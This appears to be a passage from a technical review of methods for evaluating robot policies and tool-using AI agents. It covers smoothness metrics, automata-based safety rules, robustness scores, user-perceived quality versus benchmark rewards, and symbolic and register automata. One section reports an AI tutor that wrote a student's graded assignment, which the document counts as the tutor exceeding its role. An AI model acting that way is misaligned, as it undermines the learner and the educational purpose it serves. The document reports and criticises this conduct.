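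Partial progress scores distinguished between policies that never succeeded. Wang and colleagues divided each task into stages and recorded which ones the policy completed in each attempt. Three policies failed every attempt to lift the tray, but their average progress ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 out of 1. In box packing, two policies made no measurable progress in 66% and 58% of their attempts, while ACT's failures were spread over the later stages of gripping and closing. The progress scores need some care, though, because π0.5 succeeded in 52% of its attempts to lift a pot but had an average progress of 0.41, which would be impossible if every success counted as full progress.

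Low jerk isn't always a sign of good control. The policies had lower hand jerk than human operators in 26 of 48 comparisons, although the humans were much faster and had far fewer collisions. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower jerk to the way learned policies smooth their commands, and to the small corrections people make when steering a robot remotely. The policies' slower movement may also have contributed, since following the same path at half the speed reduces jerk to one eighth, and ACT took about five times as long as the humans to pack a box.

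Jerk can also fall while task performance gets worse. In *Beyond Action Residuals*, Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of improving a trained policy, using the same 150 starting layouts of a simulated assembly task. They computed jerk only for successful rollouts, from the positions the robot actually reached.

| Method | Success rate | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 37.3% | 10.0 m/s³ |
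| Corrections to its actions, lightly smoothed | 96.0% | 29.7 m/s³ |
| Corrections to its actions, strongly smoothed | 73.3% | 19.2 m/s³ |
| Corrections inside the policy | 98.7% | 19.7 m/s³ |

The least successful policy had the lowest jerk. However, the two best methods differed in jerk by about a third, even though their success rates were close, at 96.0% and 98.7%.

### Two smoothness measures can disagree

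To compare movements of different speeds and sizes, an evaluator can make jerk dimensionless:

log[(T³ / v²) · ∫ j(t)² dt]

Here T is the duration, v the highest speed and j(t) the jerk at time t. Lower values mean smoother movement. Slowing the whole movement down evenly doesn't change the value. In *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) print the formula with T⁵ instead of T³. This makes the value depend on the unit of time, so the same movement scores worse at half the speed.

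Their second measure is the spectral arc length. It uses a Fourier transform to split the movement's speed into slow and fast oscillations, plots the strength of each frequency relative to the strength at frequency zero, and measures the curve's length up to a cutoff frequency. Hesitations and repeated corrections add fast oscillations, which lengthen the curve.

Liu and colleagues used both measures on a real two-armed robot whose policy plans about two seconds of movement at a time. The robot tends to hesitate where one plan joins the next, and their method smooths these joins. On a pouring task, the method reduced the arc length from 2.85 to 1.65 but the jerk measure only from 39.82 to 39.50. Across five tasks, the arc length improved consistently, while many of the changes in jerk weren't statistically significant. The researchers say this is because the jerk measure depends mostly on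 movement away from the joins.

They computed both measures from the policy's commands so that the motor controller's behaviour would not affect the comparison. This works for comparing policies, but a plant's stem responds to the arm's actual movement, so a farmer would need measurements taken from the positions the arm reached, like those of Yu and colleagues.

### Three ways to connect signals with symbols

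An evaluator who already scores action sequences can sort a signal's values into bins, turn the signal into true-or-false statements, or score it separately alongside the sequence. The table applies each method to four waterings with a limit of 2.0 litres a minute.

| Peak flow | Symbol with a bin | "Flow within limit" | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | water_1_to_2 | true | 0.7 |
| 1.9 | water_1_to_2 | true | 0.1 |
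| 2.1 | water_2_to_3 | false | −0.1 |
| 9.0 | water_over_3 | false | −7.0 |

Bins work like the duration bands for time and are the easiest option to add to an existing alphabet. But two nearly identical movements can fall into different bins, and an edit distance counts a change to a neighbouring bin the same as a change to a distant one.

Research on generating movements gives indirect evidence that rounding values in this way loses useful detail. *CoLA-Flow Policy* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy that builds movements from a fixed set of codes with one that uses continuous codes. Its smoothness score combines jerk with the share of energy in fast oscillations, and lower scores are smoother. On a long task with several objects, the policy with fixed codes scored 0.053 and succeeded 70% of the time, while the one with continuous codes scored 0.02 and succeeded 80% of the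 time. The two policies also used different kinds of encoder, so the rounding may not explain the whole difference. A policy that generated raw motor actions did worst, with a score of 0.22 and a success rate of 20%.

### True-or-false statements as symbols

A predicate is a statement about the current moment that is either true or false, such as "the gripper holds an object". It can combine several signals and include facts with no natural margin, such as whether a piece of food is raw. *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used predicates to run finite automata directly on robot movements.

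Their software reads positions, speeds and contacts from the simulator 20 times a second. It applies thresholds to turn these readings into predicates. "Stable grasp", for example, depends on whether the gripper holds the object and how far the object moves relative to the hand. The symbol for each step is the set of predicates that are true at that moment. Each safety rule becomes an automaton that reads these symbols. One rule is

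always (grasped → (stable grasp until released))

Its automaton checks for a release or a loss of stability once a grasp begins. If the grasp becomes unstable first, the automaton enters a failure state that it can't leave by itself. The software records the violation and resets the automaton once the robot has recovered, so it can count repeated violations in one rollout. Under another rule, a robot that has touched raw food must be cleaned before it picks up ready-to-eat food. The full set has 20 rules and 52 predicates.

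Huang and colleagues tested seven policies on LIBERO and five of them on 50 kitchen tasks from a larger benchmark, RoboCasa365. They divided the number of violations by the number of situations in which a rule applied, such as the start of a grasp, so that a robot would not look safe just because it attempted little.

On LIBERO, policies with higher success rates had fewer violations per opportunity, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365, policies with higher success rates tended to have more violations, with a correlation of +0.66. That result is based on five policies and isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that capability makes robots less safe.

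A comparison of three ways to train the same model, GR00T N1.5, gives better evidence that the success rate can rise without a matching fall in violations. The success rate was 17.8% with the worst method and 54.7% with the best, while violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, with overlapping margins of error. The kinds of violation did change. Grasps became more stable, but the robot more often failed to get objects or liquids into the intended container.

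Success was still some evidence of safety, since failed rollouts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as successful ones, depending on the policy and the benchmark. But every policy broke rules in successful rollouts too. For plating and serving food, the violation rate was higher in successful rollouts (about 0.10) than overall (0.06).

The thresholds behind the predicates are a possible weakness of this method. To check them, Huang and colleagues ran the rules on human demonstrations and had a reviewer inspect all 81 violations, along with 19 cases where the robot had followed the rule. The reviewer agreed with every verdict. The researchers then varied seven thresholds one at a time, and six made no difference. But raising the seventh, the tolerance for forbidden contact, from 20 steps to 40 (one second to two) reduced agreement with the reviewer from 100% to 75%. Demonstrations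 by skilled people contain few borderline movements, so the thresholds may matter more for clumsy robots.

A predicate can also switch on and off several times a second when readings are near its threshold. Huang and colleagues ignore some brief changes, which prevents false alarms but can hide a short, hard knock.

### Keeping the signal score separate

The third method keeps the alphabet unchanged and reports a signal score beside Path-Correctness. If the trace has the start and end times of "water", the evaluator can calculate the robustness score of the flow signal over that interval. A rover that makes all the right calls but lets the flow reach 2.4 then gets a Path-Correctness of 1 and a flow score of −0.4, so the evaluator can see that the fault lies in how the rover carried out the call.

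The separate score preserves the margin, which bins and predicates reduce to a label. Predicates are more useful when a later action depends on an earlier event, as in the rule about raw food, because an automaton can record the event. The methods also work well together, since an automaton can check that the valve closes before the arm moves while a robustness score records how close the flow came to its limit.

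### When robustness scores mislead

Because "always" takes the minimum, the worst moment alone determines the score. A flow that reaches 2.4 for a single reading gets −0.4, the same as a flow that stays at 2.4 for the entire watering. One faulty reading can turn a pass into a fail, and improving every moment except the worst leaves the score unchanged. "At some time" has the reverse problem, since one good moment is enough for a pass.

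The second force requirement in the stove task partly solves this by allowing short excesses. Another remedy is to measure how long violations last as well as how often they occur. When Huang and colleagues compared short and long kitchen tasks, these two measures moved in opposite directions. Violations per opportunity rose from about 0.03 to 0.075 on the longer tasks, but the share of the rollout spent in violation per opportunity fell.

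When a score combines different quantities, its size also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose the rover is 0.1 litres a minute below its flow limit and 5 degrees below its tilt limit. The combined score is the smaller number, 0.1, which comes from the flow. If the evaluator measures flow in millilitres a minute instead, the margins become 100 and 5, so the score is 5 and comes from the tilt. The verdict doesn't change, because it depends only on the score's sign.

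The bowl-stacking task mixes centimetres and degrees in this way, and Mensah and Kress-Gazit plotted a separate score for each requirement. An evaluator who wants one number can divide each margin by an amount in the same unit, choosing amounts that matter equally in practice, such as 0.5 litres a minute and 10 degrees. Choosing them requires a judgement about harm, much like deciding how many seconds of delay are as bad as a missing call.

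SPECOLA and SafeManip both read exact object positions and contact forces or contact lists from a simulator. A physical robot has to estimate many of these from cameras and touch sensors, whose readings arrive at different times and with different delays. Some signals may be missing, so the evaluator may not detect that a finger brushed against a bowl.

If the measurement errors have a known limit, however, a robustness score shows which verdicts are reliable. If every margin is wrong by at most ε, the final score is also wrong by at most ε, because reversing a sign, taking a minimum and taking a maximum never enlarge the largest error. A flow score of 0.1 is a reliable pass if the meter is accurate to 0.05 litres a minute, but not if it is accurate only to 0.2. This guarantee covers only the moments the sensor sampled, so a brief surge between two readings can still go unnoticed.

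## What do users notice that the sequence does not record?

A flow meter can measure how evenly the rover watered a plant, but it can't show whether the farmer understood the log entry "done". Perceived quality is how good the people who deal with an agent think the interaction or its result is. Two rollouts with the same calls, timing and flow can differ in perceived quality, because people also read messages, answer questions and have wishes they didn't include in the request.

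*Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann et al., 2025) describes a robot that gave advice in the wine aisle of a supermarket. One customer asked where to find the wine it had recommended. The robot could name only the general category of wine, which left two shelves to search. The customer complained, ignored the recommendation and chose a different wine. The robot's task was to recommend a wine, so an action sequence that ended with "recommend" would have counted as correct.

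Questionnaires and counts can miss such a failure too, because they cover only what the researchers chose to measure. Axelsson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers also write short first-hand accounts of interactions that went wrong. These accounts can show an evaluator what to start measuring, though they don't show how common a failure is.

### What the trace holds and what only the person can supply

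Perceived quality has several parts, and the trace contains evidence about each of them that a list of tool calls leaves out.

| Part | Evidence the trace can hold | What only the person can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and tone | The wording of the messages | Whether this reader understood them and found the tone right |
| Effort demanded | The number of questions, repeated answers and key presses | How tiring or annoying the effort was |
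| Waiting | The times of messages and calls | Whether the wait mattered |
| Fit with unstated preferences | The agent's choices, and the user's past behaviour if the agent has access to it | Wishes that have left no record |
| Willingness to use the agent again | Later visits, if the log covers them | The intention and the reasons for it |

Clarity depends on the listener as well as the message. In another case from Axelsson and colleagues, a rest home resident talked about a holiday, and a robot replied for about ten seconds with a relevant comment and a question. The resident said "Huh?" and changed the subject. A symbol such as "ask_question" would omit both the reply and the reaction, which a recording would contain.

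In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) studied 91 files in which software engineers at a large company had written rules for a coding agent. The rules included asking for help when unsure, sticking to the request and following the style of the surrounding code. An automaton can check a rule such as "build the test before proceeding" because it concerns the order of actions. The engineers also wanted code that other people would find easy to understand, which an automaton can't check. Dong and colleagues criticize existing analyses of agents' steps for concentrating on technical faults, such as failed tool calls.

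### What 451 people thought of one agent

The most detailed comparison of automatic scores with users' judgments is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench with 451 US adults recruited online. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of participants each covered the same 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations.

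Each participant read a description of a customer's goal, pursued it in a chat window and then filled in a survey. The first question was whether the agent had completed the task, and one of the five possible answers was that the agent had refused and clearly explained the policy behind the refusal. The other questions covered efficiency, the number of clarifying questions, the effort of answering them, how human-like the agent felt, how smooth the interaction was, the agent's overall performance, and whether the participant would use it again.

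The researchers compared the answers with τ-bench's reward, which is 1 if the final state of the database matches the expected outcome and 0 otherwise. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1. So they reported success at least as often when the benchmark recorded a failure as when it recorded a success. The other ratings had nearly the same distribution in both groups.

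Zhou and colleagues call the reward "orthogonal" to perceived quality, which slightly overstates their result. The association between the reward and participants' verdict on success had a Cramér's V of 0.168, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. In 495 independent conversations, chance alone would produce a value that high about once in a thousand, so the association is weak but probably real. Part of it seems to come from refusals. The reward was 1 in 81% of the conversations that participants classed as refusals on policy grounds, compared with 63.6% of all conversations.

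Neither the reward nor the customer's satisfaction always shows whether the agent acted correctly. A correct refusal earns a reward of 1 but leaves the customer without the refund. A customer who doesn't know the policy may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids. The reward can be wrong because the database check can reject a valid alternative solution, and because τ-bench has known errors in its tasks and rewards.

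The researchers also had language models fill in the survey for the same conversations. They examined GPT-5.1 most closely because its agreement with people was about average.

| Question | Number of options | GPT-5.1's average minus the participants' average |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent feel human-like? | 3 | +1.11 |
| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 |
| Did it complete the task? | 5 | −0.15 |

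The error is 55% of the scale's range for human-likeness and about 21% for reuse. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5.1 would have concluded that customers found the agent much more human-like and slightly less successful than they did.

The participants were playing customers, so they had no money or travel plans at stake. The chat window showed some of the agent's intermediate reasoning and tool use, which some participants found verbose and which may have made the agent seem less human. Each task had only three conversations, so the averages across tasks are more reliable than the results for any single task.

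### Predicting satisfaction from success and costs

Surveying users after every rollout is expensive, so researchers have long tried to predict satisfaction from things a computer can count. Walker, Litman and colleagues introduced an early method, *PARADISE*, in 1997 to compare spoken dialogue systems that reach the same goal in different ways.

In one example, two agents give callers train timetables. Agent A confirms each detail before moving on, while agent B asks the next question and leaves the caller to correct any misunderstanding. A typical call takes 23 utterances with A and 10 with B.

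The method first measures task success by comparing the information exchanged in each dialogue, such as the departure city, with what the task required. It corrects the agreement for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the observed share of agreement and P(E) is the share expected by chance. In invented data for 100 dialogues with each agent, P(E) is 0.079 for both agents. P(A) is 0.795 for agent A and 0.59 for agent B, so κ is 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B. Agent A is more successful but takes more of the caller's time.

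To weigh the two against each other, the evaluator asks users how satisfied they were and fits a linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict their ratings:

performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

The cᵢ are costs such as the number of utterances, the elapsed time or the number of repairs, and α and the wᵢ are weights. N rescales each measure to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If A is one standard deviation above average on both success and length, and B is one below on both, A scores α − w and B scores w − α, where w is the weight on length. A therefore scores higher only if users' ratings depend more on success than on length.

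An evaluator of tool-using agents could replace κ with Path-Correctness and count questions, corrections and seconds of waiting as penalties. Weights fitted to users' ratings would then show how many seconds of delay users dislike as much as one missing call. The weights wouldn't measure how much the delay harms a plant, so they are unsuitable for setting safety limits.

Later researchers found problems with the method. Hajdinjak and Mihelič's *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006) argues that others had neglected the choice of regression parameters and the effect of normalization on the accuracy of the predictions. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, praises the method for separating the task from how the agent conducts a dialogue, but reports that researchers now use it much less because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

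In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants' ratings hardly varied with τ-bench's reward, so a regression on those ratings would probably give the reward a small weight. That weight would reflect what customers noticed, but a correct booking would still be important.

### Counting the work an interaction demands

Effort is the easiest part of perceived quality to count. *Beyond Task Completion: Measuring Interaction Cost in Terminal User Interfaces* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent's effort can stand in for a person's. The agent operated text-based programs, such as file managers, through the keyboard. The researchers used its reasoning tokens to measure the effort of interpreting the screen and its key presses to measure the effort of operating the program. A capital letter counted as two presses because it needs Shift.

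Six experienced terminal users and an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted the same 84 tasks. The table compares their rankings of the tasks. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure for people | Measure for the agent | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | Success over three runs | 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
| Time until submission | Reasoning tokens | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.75 |
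| Key presses | Key presses | 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.88 |

How much work a task took the agent was a fairly good guide to how much work it took people, but the agent's success on a task was a poor guide to whether people could complete it. Overall success rates looked similar, at 76.4% for people and 82.9% for the agent, partly because each did better on different tasks. Navigation keys also made up a larger share of people's key presses (42.4%) than of the agent's (14.2%).

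These counts measure work, but the study reports no ratings of how participants felt about that work. A person may prefer ten easy key presses to one confusing choice. The time until submission also includes reading, planning and typing, so it doesn't measure mental effort alone.

The trace of a conversation with a tool-using agent already includes the user's share of the work, provided the user is a person. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one participant needed eight turns to return an air purifier, partly because an identity check failed, while a simulated customer with the same task needed three. Counting the simulated customer's turns would have underestimated the person's effort.

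### Symbols for corrections, repeated requests and abandonment

An evaluator who keeps using sequences can add symbols for user actions, such as "user_corrects", "user_repeats" and "user_abandons". *Interaction Readiness* (Venkatesh, 2026) suggests ways to detect similar events in conversations with a tutoring agent. Software can compare a student's messages to find repeated questions and check whether the last message shows that the student reached the goal, was still confused or gave up. Shorter replies or a repeated error may show that the student is stuck.

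With such symbols, the score can reward the wrong outcome. Suppose the farmer reads "done", asks which plant the rover watered, and gets a clear second log entry. The sequence now has eight symbols instead of the reference path's six, and two deletions repair the difference:

PC = 1 − 4/16 = 0.75

If the farmer gives up instead and the evaluator adds a single symbol for it, Path-Correctness is 1 − 2/14, or 0.857. If the farmer gives up and the log doesn't record it, the score is 1. The rover that repaired its mistake would rank last. Counting user events separately avoids this problem, as does penalizing abandonment more than a correction that leads to a good answer.

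People also express less dissatisfaction than they feel. In 50 of the tasks from Zhou and colleagues, only 1.3% of participants' messages contained a word from the list of emotion and frustration markers. When an agent looked up the wrong reservation, one participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. Counting words from their lists can also overstate dissatisfaction with the agent by including reactions that had nothing to do with its errors.

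Abandonment is especially hard to detect, because a satisfied user and a disappointed one may both stop writing. In the supermarket example, telling them apart would require knowing which bottle the customer bought. Venkatesh recommends automatic flags to select conversations for people to review. Human review isn't perfectly reliable either. When five trained raters applied the framework to a subset of the tutoring conversations, they agreed in about 75% of cases, a figure that isn't corrected for chance agreement.

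### Did the agent ask the right questions?

An agent can spare the user a correction later by asking a question early. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to score these questions. It starts with complete tasks for agents that use simulated apps and creates gaps that only the user can fill. In one task, the user wants to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist. The agent should report the problem, and the simulated user then supplies the right address.

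The 516 tasks contain three kinds of gap: the request is ambiguous, it is impossible as stated, or the user wants to approve an action first. The researchers created these gaps, so they could list the expected questions and answers for each task. A language model simulates the user and compares each of the agent's questions with this list. If a question matches one on the list, the model answers it. Otherwise, it normally tells the agent to find out or decide for itself.

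Two numbers summarize the result:

- Recall is the share of the expected questions that the agent asked.
- Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were expected.

If a task has three expected questions and the agent asks four, two of which match, recall is 2/3 and precision is 1/2. The method also handles free text by mapping many wordings of a question to one entry on a finite list. Each entry could serve as a symbol in an action sequence.

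To count as fully successful, the agent must complete the task and reach 100% recall. Low precision doesn't cause a failure, because nobody can list every reasonable question. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model tested, succeeded in 48.6% of the tasks, with 69.4% recall and 59.9% precision.

A second experiment varied how much of the missing information GPT-5.5 could get. It completed 41.8% of the tasks under the normal rules, 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer anything, and 78.1% when it had all the answers in advance.

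Recall was 100% in completed tasks and between 37% and 40% in failed ones. The researchers had removed information that the agent needed, so missing a question usually made success impossible, and no real users rated the conversations. The difference therefore doesn't show that recall predicts satisfaction. In one task, the agent should ask for up to five confirmations, one for each coworker the user might have forgotten to invite. Recall measures whether the agent covered all five, but not whether a person would have found the questions tedious.

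### Turning preferences into a checklist

A question to the user can be unnecessary because the agent could have worked out the answer. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone. The agent receives a log of 3,051 past events from an invented user's life. It can infer some of the tasks' missing details from this log, and can get the others only by asking the user.

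For example, Jordan asks the agent for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow. The log shows which restaurant that is, so asking about it wastes Jordan's time. The booking time and party size depend on the occasion, so the agent has to ask for them. The agent could make the right sequence of calls but enter the wrong restaurant or time, and so complete a booking Jordan doesn't want.

Each task has a rubric, a checklist of conditions that the finished rollout must meet. Some items cover the action itself, such as whether the agent made a reservation, and others cover Jordan's preferences, such as whether it chose the right restaurant. A language model checks each item against the record of the rollout, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all of them.

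Claude Opus 5 did best. It met 91.6% of the action items, 76.3% of the preference items it could infer and 51.3% of those it had to ask about. It succeeded in 47.7% of the tasks. Sometimes an agent recognized that a detail was missing and guessed. In other cases it didn't notice that there was a choice to make, as when it booked a trip on the app's default dates.

The researchers also tried a step in which the agent looked for gaps and asked its questions before starting. Precision here also falls when the agent repeats a request or asks for something in the log.

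| Agent | Extra step | Success | Recall | Precision | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | No | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | Yes | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

Both agents succeeded more often but also asked more unnecessary questions. Whether the higher success rate is worth the extra questions depends on how much users mind them, which the benchmark can't measure because Jordan is a fictional user. Ratings from real users could determine how much weight to give each, as in PARADISE.

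The checklist is also only as accurate as its writers' view of Jordan's preferences. They revised the event log where it gave weak evidence for a preference, so each item has a clear answer. Real people's habits are often less consistent. Some tasks include a change of habit, such as a recent switch from window to aisle seats, and the agents' preference scores were lower on those tasks than on the whole benchmark.

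### When can a language model stand in for the user?

Language models used as judges have matched human judgments closely on some questions and poorly on others. Ning and colleagues found that their judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the rubric items in 100 rollouts. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.1's estimates of how human-like an agent seemed to customers were off by more than half the rating scale.

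The studies differed in the models they used and in the kinds of question those models answered. A model can check a rubric item such as "the reservation is for the usual restaurant" against the record and the user profile. The answer to "Would you use this agent again?" depends on the user's experience, which a model can only guess from the conversation. High agreement on rubric items like the first is therefore no reason to trust a model's answers about user experience.

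Similarly, simulated users usually gave suitable answers to individual questions in two checks, but this doesn't show that whole conversations with them resemble those with real people. Chen and colleagues found four wrong replies among 312 from their simulated user, a rate of 1.3%. In iPrefBench, 96.6% of the replies were faithful to Jordan's profile or to the hidden details of the task, and answered only what the agent had asked.

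Zhou and colleagues compared whole conversations with human and simulated customers. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages but 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. Polite phrases appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to give more information at the start and complain less. The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people but reached 77.8% with one of the simulated customers, probably because simulated customers were easier to deal with.

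The researchers combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Four measures cover the user's behaviour, one covers the agent's success rate and one covers the survey answers. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best of 31 simulated users, which ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

Telling a model to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but the share of its messages that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

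Agreement among simulated users is also weak evidence about real users. In AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5's success rate was between 39.2% and 44.5% with three different models as the user. This suggests that the choice among these models doesn't affect the result much, but all three may differ from people in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If the agents rank differently with people, the evaluator shouldn't rely on the simulated result for claims about real users.

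### A pleasant agent can be wrong

Asking real people avoids the errors of simulated users, but people can rate a bad result highly if they don't know that an answer is false or if they want something the agent shouldn't do. Two conversations that Venkatesh analysed show why an evaluation needs to judge correctness and interaction separately. Both come from StudyChat, a collection of conversations between university students and an AI tutor whose only known instruction was to be a helpful assistant.

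In conversation 17, a student had installed version 1.0.0 of a programming library and was getting errors. The tutor read the error messages, stayed on the subject and explained its suggestions briefly in a suitable tone. But its instructions were for an older version and couldn't fix the problem. The tutor would have been rated highly for its manner despite a mistake that a technical check would have found.

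In conversation 16, a student's assignment was to watch a documentary and write a short personal response. The student gave the tutor a few notes to turn into the finished text, and the tutor wrote a fluent response that the student could submit. The response would have passed checks for accuracy and safety, and it was exactly what the student had asked for. Venkatesh still counts the conversation as a failure, because a tutor should have helped the student develop the response instead of writing it.

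| Conversation | Content | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Accurate and fluent | Unsuitable for a tutor |
| 17 | Wrong for the installed version | Responsive and suitable |

Venkatesh made these judgments, not the students. The student in conversation 16 may have been delighted, so the failure might not have shown up in a satisfaction survey either. To detect it, the evaluator needs a statement of what a tutor may and may not do. Venkatesh coded 50 conversations and found that the tutor exceeded or misjudged its role more often than it kept to it. The sample is too small to show how common this is among AI tutors.

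*Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an agent that guides people through physical tasks, such as applying a tourniquet, and keeps observers' records separate from participants' ratings. Observers record success, time and errors, including errors the participant didn't notice. Participants rate the клarity of the guidance, its ease of use and their satisfaction, among other things. A high rating for clarity doesn't show that the tourniquet is tight enough to be safe.

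Averaging scores for correctness and perceived quality would let a high score on one offset a low score on the other. A rover that gave a plant the wrong dose could regain points by writing a friendly log entry. An evaluator can avoid this by requiring a correct result first and using perceived quality to compare the rollouts that pass. Failed rollouts are still worth rating, because a high rating may mean that the user didn't notice the failure and won't correct it.

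## How far can an alphabet be extended before the method stops working?

An evaluator could address each failure described so far by adding symbols, such as one for slow watering and another for a jolting arm. In principle, this works for anything the trace records. But if every distinct trace had its own symbol, a new rollout, however good, would almost never match a reference path. The practical limit comes much earlier, because every new symbol makes it harder to write references, collect enough examples and label steps correctly.

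### What the extra symbols cost

Suppose an agent has 24 tools, and each symbol should also record one of four duration bands, three force bands and three user reactions. The alphabet grows from 24 symbols to 24 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 864, and the number of possible adjacent pairs grows from 576 to 746,496. Some combinations never occur (writing a log entry involves no force, for example), but someone still has to decide which of the others are acceptable. Listing the tools and the three properties separately would take only 24 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 34 labels.

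An automaton learned from data also needs more examples. Cho and colleagues give a formula for the number of traces that is enough to observe every transition. If there are r transitions and each appears in a random trace with a probability of at least p, then

N ≥ ln(r / δ) / p

traces will contain all of them with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the values they use for SWE-agent, N is 693. If every symbol splits into four equally common duration bands, each transition splits into 16 rarer ones and N rises to about 15,500. Splitting every symbol into all 36 combinations of duration, force and reaction raises it to about 1.8 million. Real bands aren't equally common, so these figures are rough. Even with the original alphabet, rare commands kept appearing in the SWE-agent data until about 1,200 traces.

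The same paper shows that a model can predict poorly when it divides its data too finely. From the SWE-agent traces, RPNI, an older learning method, produced an automaton with 59,510 states, compared with 25 for the method of Cho and colleagues. The larger automaton had an error of 4.28 bits per step when predicting the next symbol, and the smaller one had an error of 1.07. The larger automaton was therefore worse than using each symbol's overall frequency with no automaton, which gave an error of 2.85. RPNI normally needs negative examples to merge states and had none here, but its predictions were poor because most states had too few observations.

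The number of reference paths also multiplies. If two bands are acceptable at each of six steps, one path becomes 2⁶ = 64 paths, and with three acceptable bands it becomes 3⁶ = 729. A program can list them all, but it can't determine whether every combination is acceptable, since small delays can add up.

Bands also create sharp differences that aren't in the task. With an edge at 30 seconds, waterings of 29.9 and 30.1 seconds get different symbols. If only the shorter one matches the rover's reference path, the extra 0.2 seconds lowers Path-Correctness from 1 to 0.846. If the clock is accurate only to half a second, the same watering could get either symbol.

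Finally, some symbols are hard to assign. Software can read a tool's name from the log without error, but a person or a language model has to judge whether "the user is annoyed" applies. If each label is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all the labels in a 20-step sequence are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, each label would have to be right 99.7% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in difficult rollouts, so more sequences would have no errors, but some would have many.

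A single wrong label can greatly affect the score. If the rover's scan is mislabeled, CORE counts that step and the next three calls as harmful, even though the rollout was perfect.

### Conditions in place of symbols

Much of this growth comes from listing values one by one. A symbolic automaton labels its transitions with conditions instead of single symbols. Habermehl and Loulergue (2026), in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras*, give the example of UTF-16, a standard character encoding. An ordinary automaton that covers every code needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536 transitions from each state, whereas a symbolic one can use a single transition for a range such as "a to z".

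For the rover, the transition for "water" could require a duration of 20 to 30 seconds and a force below 5 newtons. Such a condition resembles a guard in a timed automaton, but it tests values recorded with the call instead of clocks. A path with six conditions replaces the 64 paths. The evaluator can still compute an edit distance if a call counts as a match whenever it meets the condition in the reference path. A condition can also allow a few centimetres either way, so that the rover that moved to 3.001 metres instead of 3.000 still matches.

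A condition such as a 30-second limit still separates 29.9 seconds from 30.1. However, its cutoff is there because the task sets a limit, while dividing a range into four bands creates three cutoffs whether or not anything important changes at those points.

Software for ordinary automata needs a finite alphabet, so an evaluator may want to turn the conditions back into symbols. *Reasoning about Regular Properties* (2023) describes a method that groups values that no condition distinguishes and gives each group a symbol. If the only condition on duration is "20 to 30 seconds", four bands become two groups, inside and outside that range. But the number of groups can grow quickly with the number of independent conditions. According to *Symbolic Automata* (2023), an expression of size N can require on the order of 2ᴺ combinations. Ten independent true-or-false conditions can produce 1,024 groups,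 so at that point it is better to keep the conditions as they are. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) does this in tests of automated driving, using conditions on variables that describe the scenario.

### Comparing a value with an earlier one

A condition in a symbolic automaton applies to one call at a time, so it can require the rover to water plant A, but not to water whichever plant it scanned earlier. The evaluator can get around this by writing a separate path for each of three plants, but writing one for each of a million customer numbers is impractical.

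Register automata solve the problem by storing values for later comparison. *A Robust Class of Data Languages and an Application to Learning* (2014) traces the idea to the "finite-memory automata" of Kaminski and Francez. When the rover scans a plant, the automaton stores the plant's name in a register x. The transition for "water" then requires the plant named in the call to match x. The same two transitions work for any number of plants.

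*Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* (Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the principle with sequences of up to three numbers that read the same forwards and backwards. The automaton stores the first number and compares a later one with it, so it accepts 3, 1, 3 and rejects 3, 1, 2. It doesn't need a list of possible numbers because it only checks whether two numbers are equal.

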